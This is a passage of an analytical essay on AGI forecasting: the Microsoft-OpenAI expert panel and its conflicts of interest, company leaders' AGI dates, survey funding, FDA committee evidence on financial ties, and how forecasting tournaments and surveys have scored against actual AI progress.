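The companies explicitly tied the terms in the first two rows to the panel's verdict. They wrote only "until Artificial General Intelligence" for the exclusive rights, and the limits on computing power applied until someone declared AGI. If the panel had taken a year to verify a declaration, the companies might have disagreed about which terms applied in the meantime.

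An early verdict would have benefited OpenAI mainly by ending its payments to Microsoft, which were 20% of revenue according to the Ars Technica article *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If OpenAI's revenue were, hypothetically, $50 billion a year, each year's delay would have been worth $10 billion to Microsoft, minus the share of some revenue that Microsoft paid OpenAI. An early verdict would also have let OpenAI keep its research methods to itself and sell through other cloud companies. Keeping the methods secret would have mattered less each year, since Microsoft was due to lose access to them after 2030 anyway.

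Microsoft appears to have wanted a late verdict, but its stake in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, makes this less certain. If official confirmation of AGI had raised OpenAI's value by 10%, Microsoft would have gained $13.5 billion on paper, more than a year of revenue share in the same example. Its preference would have depended on how investors reacted, which nobody could know in advance.

Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, called the panel a win for Microsoft, which had reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely on the basis of one impressive model. The panel did protect against that, but not against a late declaration, because the experts could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. If OpenAI had built AGI and found it convenient not to announce it, the published terms gave the panel no way to do so instead. That silence would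 have suited both companies at times, but not governments or anyone else who wanted to know whether AGI had been built.

### What the companies did not publish

Microsoft and OpenAI's joint statements don't name any panel members or specify who would appoint them, how many there would be, what criteria they would use or what majority they would need. *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, a report from the time of the announcement, notes that the missing details left it unclear how the experts would verify anything. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* adds that a joint podcast made it clear that Altman and Nadella shared neither a definition of AGI nor a timeline for it.

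The word "independent" would presumably have excluded employees of the two companies, but it might or might not have excluded a professor who owned Microsoft shares through a pension fund, ran experiments on free Azure computing or hoped to place students at OpenAI. If each company had appointed half the members, the panel could have been balanced even if no member was independent.

On 27 February 2026, after OpenAI announced new investors and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published a joint statement to reassure people that their own deal was intact. It said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it remained the same, but it described neither. The 2019 definition later came out in court, but the 2023 agreement had reportedly changed the test, and the companies have not said which version the panel would have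 used. The choice of version could have changed the panel's verdict, because a system might earn $100 billion as a popular assistant while people remained better at most valuable work.

Two months later the question lost most of its financial importance. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft stopped paying a share to OpenAI. It kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

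Willison and the Ars Technica article both take the phrase about technology progress to refer to the AGI clause, and Willison concludes that the clause is dead. That is reasonable, since the payments and the exclusive licence no longer depend on AGI. However, the April statement doesn't mention AGI, the panel, or Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods. Under the October terms, that access would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. If that term survives, the panel could still end the access before 2030 by verifying AGI. The statements don't show that the panel ever had any members.

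The companies said the change gave them more certainty. It also reduced the conflict of interest by removing most of what either side could gain. A payment that ends in 2030 may suit one company better than the other, but neither can make it end sooner by arguing about what a machine can do.

### Company leaders' dates

Company leaders have larger financial stakes in AGI than almost anyone else who forecasts it, and they give some of the earliest dates. The table combines statements quoted in the late 2025 press article *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* with those in The Decoder, the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, and LEAP.

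| Forecaster | What they forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" | 2025 or the next few years |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | "Powerful AI", the term he prefers to AGI | As early as 2026 |
| Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, 2025 | A fully autonomous AI researcher, which they would define when the time came | By March 2028 |
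| Laboratory leaders counted by Sarma and colleagues, early 2026 | AGI, with varying definitions | About 2027 to 2030 |
| Median LEAP superforecaster, 2026 | AGI by LEAP's definition, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| Median LEAP expert, 2026 | AGI by LEAP's definition, if before 2100 | 2050 |

Some of the 20-year gap comes from comparing different kinds of statement. "As early as 2026" describes the early end of a range, so it is closer to the year by which a forecaster sees a 10% chance than to the year by which they see a 50% chance. AI researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, which is only a year later than Amodei's date, even though HLMI is a demanding bar. OpenAI's March 2028 date is a target, and companies often set targets that they don't expect to meet. The target is also easier to hit if OpenAI decides at the time what counts as meeting it.

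Even so, most researchers don't share the leaders' expectations. The leaders may be giving earlier dates than they believe in order to please investors. They may also know more, since they see systems before release, or they may have entered the business because they already expected AGI soon. Any of these would explain why people with money at stake give early dates, so the correlation alone can't show that financial interest is the cause.

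Company staff on the LEAP panel gave ordinary forecasts even though many of them presumably own shares, which counts against a simple financial explanation. But staff own far less than a founder does and don't usually raise capital, so we can't tell from their answers how running a company affects a forecast.

Sarma and colleagues also argue that financial stakes are a sign of sincerity, because capital investment reflects informed bets by people with "skin in the game", who will lose money if they are wrong. This is true of investment in AI in general but less convincing for AGI dates, because a data centre can pay for itself by running useful chatbots even if AGI takes until 2050. Much of the money also belongs to other people, and an early AGI date may have helped persuade them to invest.

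A fairer comparison would ask leaders the same questions that LEAP asks its panel, in private and with the same definition. If the years to which they privately gave a 50% chance were much later than the ones they state publicly, that would be good evidence that they shade their public forecasts. Researchers could also follow people who leave a company and sell their shares. If their forecasts suddenly moved later, that would suggest shading too, though people who leave also lose access to unreleased systems, and some leave because they have changed their minds.

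### Who pays for the surveys

Survey organisers usually have no shares in AI companies, but they need grants. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has supported both AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute. It also funds a lot of work on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Early dates for human-level AI and high estimates of risk make that work look more urgent, so a critic could suspect the organisers of favouring results that suit their funder.

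Katja Grace answers this charge in AI Impacts' FAQ. She accepts that funding is a reasonable thing to worry about, but says money for this kind of survey has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. She also points out that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents, to reduce non-response bias. It would be strange, she argues, to spend $100,000 paying 2,000 people in many countries $50 each and then reintroduce bias to please a funder.

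Her second argument is the better one. Easy access to funding protects an organiser only if the possible funders want different things, and the people willing to pay for surveys about AGI may well have similar views on its importance. Paying respondents cost money and made the survey more accurate. But the payments don't rule out a subtler influence on which questions are asked or how they are worded. That influence needn't involve any dishonesty, because an organiser who thinks AI risk is important will naturally ask about it.

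The survey's design limits how far a funder could influence the results, because AI Impacts rarely changes the questions and outsiders can reanalyse the data. The results also don't consistently support the case a funder might want to make for urgency, since the survey's date for FAOL is 2116. Correcting for ties to Effective Altruism made little difference to LEAP's results. Funding may still have had an effect, but nobody has shown that it has changed either survey's dates.

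Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Their examples of what can go wrong involve benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI models. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed didn't know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. The specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard differed substantially from the version it released.

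These cases matter for expert panels because panelists rely on test scores. A panelist with no financial ties may forecast an early date after seeing an inflated result, and removing conflicted members would not prevent that. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, so they may err in the same direction. They therefore want funding and institutional ties disclosed more clearly, and the sources of data documented publicly.

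RAND has its own interests in its report, which it partly discloses. It paid for the report out of operating income and philanthropic gifts. It publishes a list of donors and says that they have no influence on its findings. The report recommends that governments and philanthropists increase funding for independent evaluation, and it names RAND among the organisations that do this work. RAND could therefore receive some of that money, although the recommendation may still be right, since people who do a job often know best why it needs funding.

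### Money and votes on drug committees

Nobody has measured how financial ties affect judgements about AGI, but researchers have studied their effect in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether the evidence supports a drug. The experts' votes and many of their financial ties are public, so researchers can compare the two.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of committee members stepped aside. Some kinds of conflict were weakly related to voting. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at most meetings, but would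 not have changed any outcome. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns against industry influence, and a stronger result would have served its cause better.

*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a longer record, covering nearly 1,400 committee members from 1997 to 2011, and separated people with ties to one company from people with ties to several. Members whose only financial interest was in the drug's maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting for the drug, compared with members without ties. If a member without ties had an even chance of voting yes, that would correspond to a 60% chance. Members who sat on the advisory board of that company alone had almost five times the odds of members without ties, which would correspond to a chance of about 83% on the same assumption. Members with interests in both the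 company and its competitors showed no clear bias.

These are also correlations. A company may invite people onto its advisory board because they already think well of its drugs, in which case they would have voted for the drugs without being paid. The size of the difference still matters to anyone who appoints a panel, because these members tend to favour the company whatever the reason.

The findings suggest that a question about "ties to the AI industry" is too broad. An adviser to OpenAI alone may be a greater problem on a panel that judges OpenAI's system than someone who has advised OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The effect could be larger or smaller on an AGI panel than on a drug committee. Drug committees vote on evidence from controlled trials, whereas an AGI panel might have to apply words such as "most" and "outperform" with little else to go on, which would give each member's interests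 more room to influence the vote.

### Safeguards for an AGI panel

The easiest safeguard is disclosure. Each member would state their employer, shares, grants and consulting work, along with any past public forecasts. A survey can also publish its results with and without people who have a given interest. LEAP could do this for its AGI date if it asked members about their shareholdings. But readers may not know how much to discount an answer, and the person who discloses may feel freer to exaggerate. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in a jar. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. These advisers exaggerated more when the other person knew about the incentive, and the other person did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

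Recusing members from votes where they have a conflict of interest deals with the problem, but it is awkward in a small industry. An OpenAI employee who doesn't vote on OpenAI's systems would still have a reason to vote against Google's. A sensible rule would also bar employees of direct competitors from voting, which could leave few voters on a panel with many company members.

Another approach is to accept members with known interests and balance them. Suppose a panel of five decides by simple majority, and each impartial member has an independent 40% chance of voting that AGI exists.

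| Members | Chance that the panel says yes |
|---|---|
| Five impartial | 32% |
| Four impartial, one certain to vote yes | 52% |
| Four impartial, one certain to vote no | 18% |
| Three impartial, one certain yes and one certain no | 35% |

On a panel of five, one committed member can change the result a great deal, and a committed opponent almost cancels the effect. But the other three members then decide the result, so the panel loses some of the benefit of asking five people. If Microsoft and OpenAI had each appointed one member of a panel of three, the third member might have decided the result alone.

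Fixing the criteria in advance limits what a biased member can do. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* argues that OpenAI's bar was neither concrete nor easy to observe. It asks what share of people a system must outperform, whether anyone could measure this before the system was in use, and how to value many jobs. The parties should settle such questions before they know which system the panel will judge or who will gain from a strict reading. But criteria can become outdated, as the Metaculus tests show, so the contract also needs a rule for revising them that doesn't favour whichever side is ahead.

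The panel should also publish its reasons, because outsiders would learn very little from a bare "no". If the panel reported that a system met the standard in 40 occupations and failed in six, and included the test results and dissenting opinions, others could look for mistakes and members would find it harder to apply a stricter standard next time. A company might object to publishing details of an unreleased system, but the panel could withhold technical methods and still report what the system could do.

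Excluding everyone with a connection to an AI company would be simpler, but it would remove experts the panels need. LEAP would lose 22% of the experts in its first three waves, and ESPAI already has too few researchers from the leading companies. Sarma and colleagues point out that the laboratories own the most informative evidence on how far AI is automating AI research, such as internal productivity figures and records of code changes. Outsiders learn about this largely from laboratory researchers, who have an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution. A panel without insiders could end up relying on company announcements, with nobody who knew which questions to ask about them.

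Drug committees avoid this conflict of interest by separating the people who present evidence from the people who vote. The company presents its data and answers questions, and an industry representative sits on the committee without a vote. An AGI panel could work the same way. Company engineers would give the panel access to the system, help it run the tests, explain the failures, and leave before the vote.

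## Checking the forecasts against what happened

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of a forecaster's squared errors. On the Olympiad question alone, the two groups would score

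Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

Domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

The worst possible score is 1, and someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives scores of 0.146 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters. (Brier's original formula doubles every score on a yes-or-no question, so results from different studies may be on different scales.)

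One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since about one in 43 of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 2.3% will happen. Smaller differences in skill take a long record to detect. Suppose that events of some kind happen 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 50%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, will average 0.21 and 0.25 respectively. But luck affects each score so much that the better forecaster's expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after more than 80 independent questions.

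AGI's arrival will be only one such event, and the early deadlines won't help much. One tournament question asks whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Both groups will score very well if he doesn't (0.0001 and 0.0081) and very badly if he does (0.98 and 0.83).

Forecasters therefore test themselves on nearer questions. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. They point to the US intelligence tournament of 2011–2015, which showed that organisers who keep score can find people and methods that do much better than simple baselines. But using near-term scores to judge forecasts of when AGI will arrive assumes that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting, which needs to be tested separately.

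### What the 2022 tournament's first results show

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the organisers published the first scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
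|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same rapid improvement in language models produced all four results, so together they may favour the experts by little more than a single result would, a factor of two to four. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 64 to 1, but only if the results were independent.

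Experts may have been more accurate than superforecasters about AI partly because specialists tend to be optimistic about their own fields. Experts in climate technology also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but that made them less accurate. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

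Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The gap between the public's average score and the typical participant's was as large as the gap between the 3rd and 50th percentiles. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

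Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, run by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. The actual scores fell at the far high end of the ranges they had thought possible.

### Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030

Few participants in the tournament gave very early dates for human-level AI, but many did in a survey run by the website AI Digest. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people forecast how AI would progress during 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% by 2040. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, most had found the survey through social media or a newsletter, and most of those with experience in AI had five years of it or less. The respondents were self-selected, but their forecasts are useful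 for testing whether people with early dates expect too much progress.

| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
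| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The respondents' benchmark forecasts were about right overall. They were too high on one benchmark, clearly too low on Cybench and somewhat low on OSWorld. Some respondents who gave low Cybench forecasts thought companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous.

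The benchmark forecasts were easier than they look in the table, because most respondents answered after the year's first big surprise. OpenAI's o3 model, announced while the survey was open, raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-bench from 55% to about 72%. Of the 413 people on the leaderboard, 275 answered after the announcement, according to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a post by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts fast AI progress and helped create the follow-up survey.

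The forecast for annualised revenue (what a company would earn in a year at its current rate) was the furthest off. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew by a factor of about 4.8. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion. By contrast, respondents overestimated the growth in public concern about technology, which rose only slightly.

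They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median chances were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomous action. All three ratings went up, so the average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could score it.)

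### LEAP's first results

LEAP's panel was much too cautious about AI progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, its members forecast the best score on the test's hard problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years ahead of the median forecast.

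The median forecast of 14% was too low, but the size of the error is uncertain. According to a reader of the post, the subset in use had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% means it solved five, and the forecast amounts to about two. With so few problems, chance alone gives the 33% a range of roughly 15% to 58%. The reader also noted that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each but three different ones between them, so the field as a whole had moved from three problems to five. The test's problems also change every quarter, so later scores could be lower, although the institute will count at least 33% when it resolves the question.

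Another LEAP question used METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. When the survey wave opened on 20 April 2026, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was 18 minutes short of the experts' median, with more than seven months left in the year. The technology writer Ramez Naam puts the same model at about four hours, which would exceed all three medians.

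The experts' median implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR's update showed that it had already doubled. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 80,000 Hours founder Todd (2026) explains similar mistakes in his own forecasts. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but it was unclear in early 2025 whether this would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

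Todd is a LEAP panelist who had argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has a stake in showing that others were too cautious. But his figures include his own errors. He forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists expected. The best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025 and was 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July. Todd adds that most forecasters have so far been right to expect little effect on employment or economic output.

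Superforecasters gave the earliest date when the task was forecasting itself. They expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, which tests how well AI systems predict events, by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. In July 2026 the institute found that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). The agents had not yet beaten the humans, so the question remains open, but the public's date now looks much too late.

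Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many of the panelists who gave early dates also thought the milestone would mean little. The human score comes from a single round in 2024, many questions concern data such as weather and share prices, and so many AI systems enter that one could pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial reason to stress these points, but anyone who uses a benchmark to judge AGI forecasts has to answer similar objections.

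### Milestones and predictions from further back

Some of the dates forecast in AI Impacts' 2016 survey have now passed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gave 2024 for translating languages and 2026 for writing high-school essays. Chatbots could arguably do both by 2023, earlier than forecast. The respondents also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop worker can by about 2022, but that took longer than they expected.

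Three milestones, two early and one late, are too few to show a pattern, and a full count would be open to dispute. AI Impacts asks when a task will be feasible, not when a machine will do it, so nobody may ever demonstrate some of the tasks. It kept all the 2016 tasks in its later surveys whether or not it thought machines could already do them, and it didn't ask a panel to rule on each one. About half the milestones should be late, because each date is when the forecast chance reaches 50%. A count made before the dates have passed will contain too many early milestones, because an early success can be counted at once, while a milestone due in 2031 can't be late until 2032.

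*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares forecasts for 18 tasks from the 2016 survey and finds that by 2022 and 2023, 15 had moved later and three earlier. This suggests that later respondents thought the 2016 dates too optimistic, but part of the shift may be an artefact of the method. The fitted curves start at zero probability on the day of the survey, so even a task that machines can already do gets a future date, and that date moves later every time AI Impacts repeats the question.

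The largest miss may be in mathematics. Todd reports that researchers in the December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Formal validation could take years, but if the proof holds, the survey's median was about 28 years too late.

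Much older predictions were wrong in the other direction. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like those still open. Armstrong and Sotala also found no clear difference between the dates given by experts and by non-experts. This suggests that experts' knowledge of AI had little effect on the dates they chose in those decades, and that a forecast of "about 20 years" deserves suspicion unless the forecaster can explain it.

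### From next year's benchmarks to AGI

The respondents to the 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks and expected HLMI by 2030. The AI Futures Project says this would "naively" indicate that HLMI is on track for about 2030. (It describes HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, whereas Epoch AI quotes a definition that seems to include physical ones.)

Errors in short-term forecasts give some reason to doubt long-term ones, because both depend on beliefs about how fast AI improves. If an expert expects AI to reach a benchmark score in 2030 and it does so within weeks, the expert probably underestimates the pace of progress, and it would be odd to correct the benchmark forecast but leave the AGI date alone. The tournament's results fit this. The domain experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters did, both to AGI by 2050 and to the AI results that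 occurred.

But comparing people within each group gives no support for this. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance. In the tournament, people's accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought long-term catastrophes were. That result is only indirect evidence, because it is about risk rather than AGI dates and most of the questions had nothing to do with AI. Still, if near-term accuracy were a strong guide to the long term, one of these comparisons should have shown some sign of it.

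One reason may be that people can agree on what benchmark results to expect but disagree about what the benchmarks measure. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, one of the people behind the AI 2027 scenario, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark progress indicates progress towards AGI. No benchmark result can settle that dispute, since both of them might have predicted it.

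Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the strongest case that benchmarks overstate progress. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and about nine minutes long at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The time horizons that people extrapolate from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

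Some of this gap comes from the unit of measurement. METR times a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would reduce the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to about threefold. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because the length of real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so the length of real tasks would reach today's benchmark figure in 20 months if it doubled every four months, but in five years if it doubled once a year. Five months of data from one company aren't enough to show which rate is closer.

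Another problem is how far ahead the forecasts look. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. But 2050 is almost 30 times as far away as 300 days, and nobody has shown how much of the superforecasters' advantage remains at that range.

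### Which way the errors point

Near-term scores can't show which forecaster has the right AGI date, but a group whose near-term forecasts keep missing in the same direction has probably made a similar error in its AGI date.

| Group | Date for AGI or HLMI | Errors so far | Likely direction of the error in the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 2050, if before 2100 | Too slow on hard programming problems, nearly overtaken on time horizons | Too late |
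| LEAP superforecasters | 2047, if before 2100 | Too slow on revenue, nearly overtaken on time horizons | Too late |
| Researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey | 2042 | Far too slow on mathematics, if the proof holds | Perhaps too late |
| Respondents to the 2025 survey | 2030 | About right on benchmarks, too slow on revenue | Unclear |
| AI 2027 scenario | Superintelligence during 2027 | Too fast on most measures | Too early |

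The last row shows that forecasters can also overestimate the pace of progress. AI 2027, published in April 2025, was a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecasts and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. For example, they had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the scenario. At 75% of the pace, events that the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would happen around the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect a longer delay because they think growth in computing power and research staff will slow.

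How much LEAP's date should be corrected depends on what its members think is still needed to get from today's systems to AGI. Imagine two experts who both in 2026 forecast AGI for 2050. The first expects 20 years of progress on the abilities that benchmarks measure, followed by four years on everything else, such as reliability over long projects. The second expects four years of progress on the benchmarked abilities, followed by 20 on everything else. If benchmark progress turns out to be twice as fast as they thought, the first should now say 2040, which is ten years earlier, and the second 2048, which is two years earlier.

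Some panelists had probably taken the miss on LiveCodeBench Pro into account when they gave their AGI dates in the spring of 2026, so the panel may already have made part of the correction. Their time horizon forecasts in the same wave were still low, which suggests that they hadn't adjusted enough. The Forecasting Research Institute could check this by publishing the AGI dates of the panelists who came closest on the 2026 questions alongside everyone else's, and by asking each panelist how much of the time before AGI they expect benchmark progress to take.
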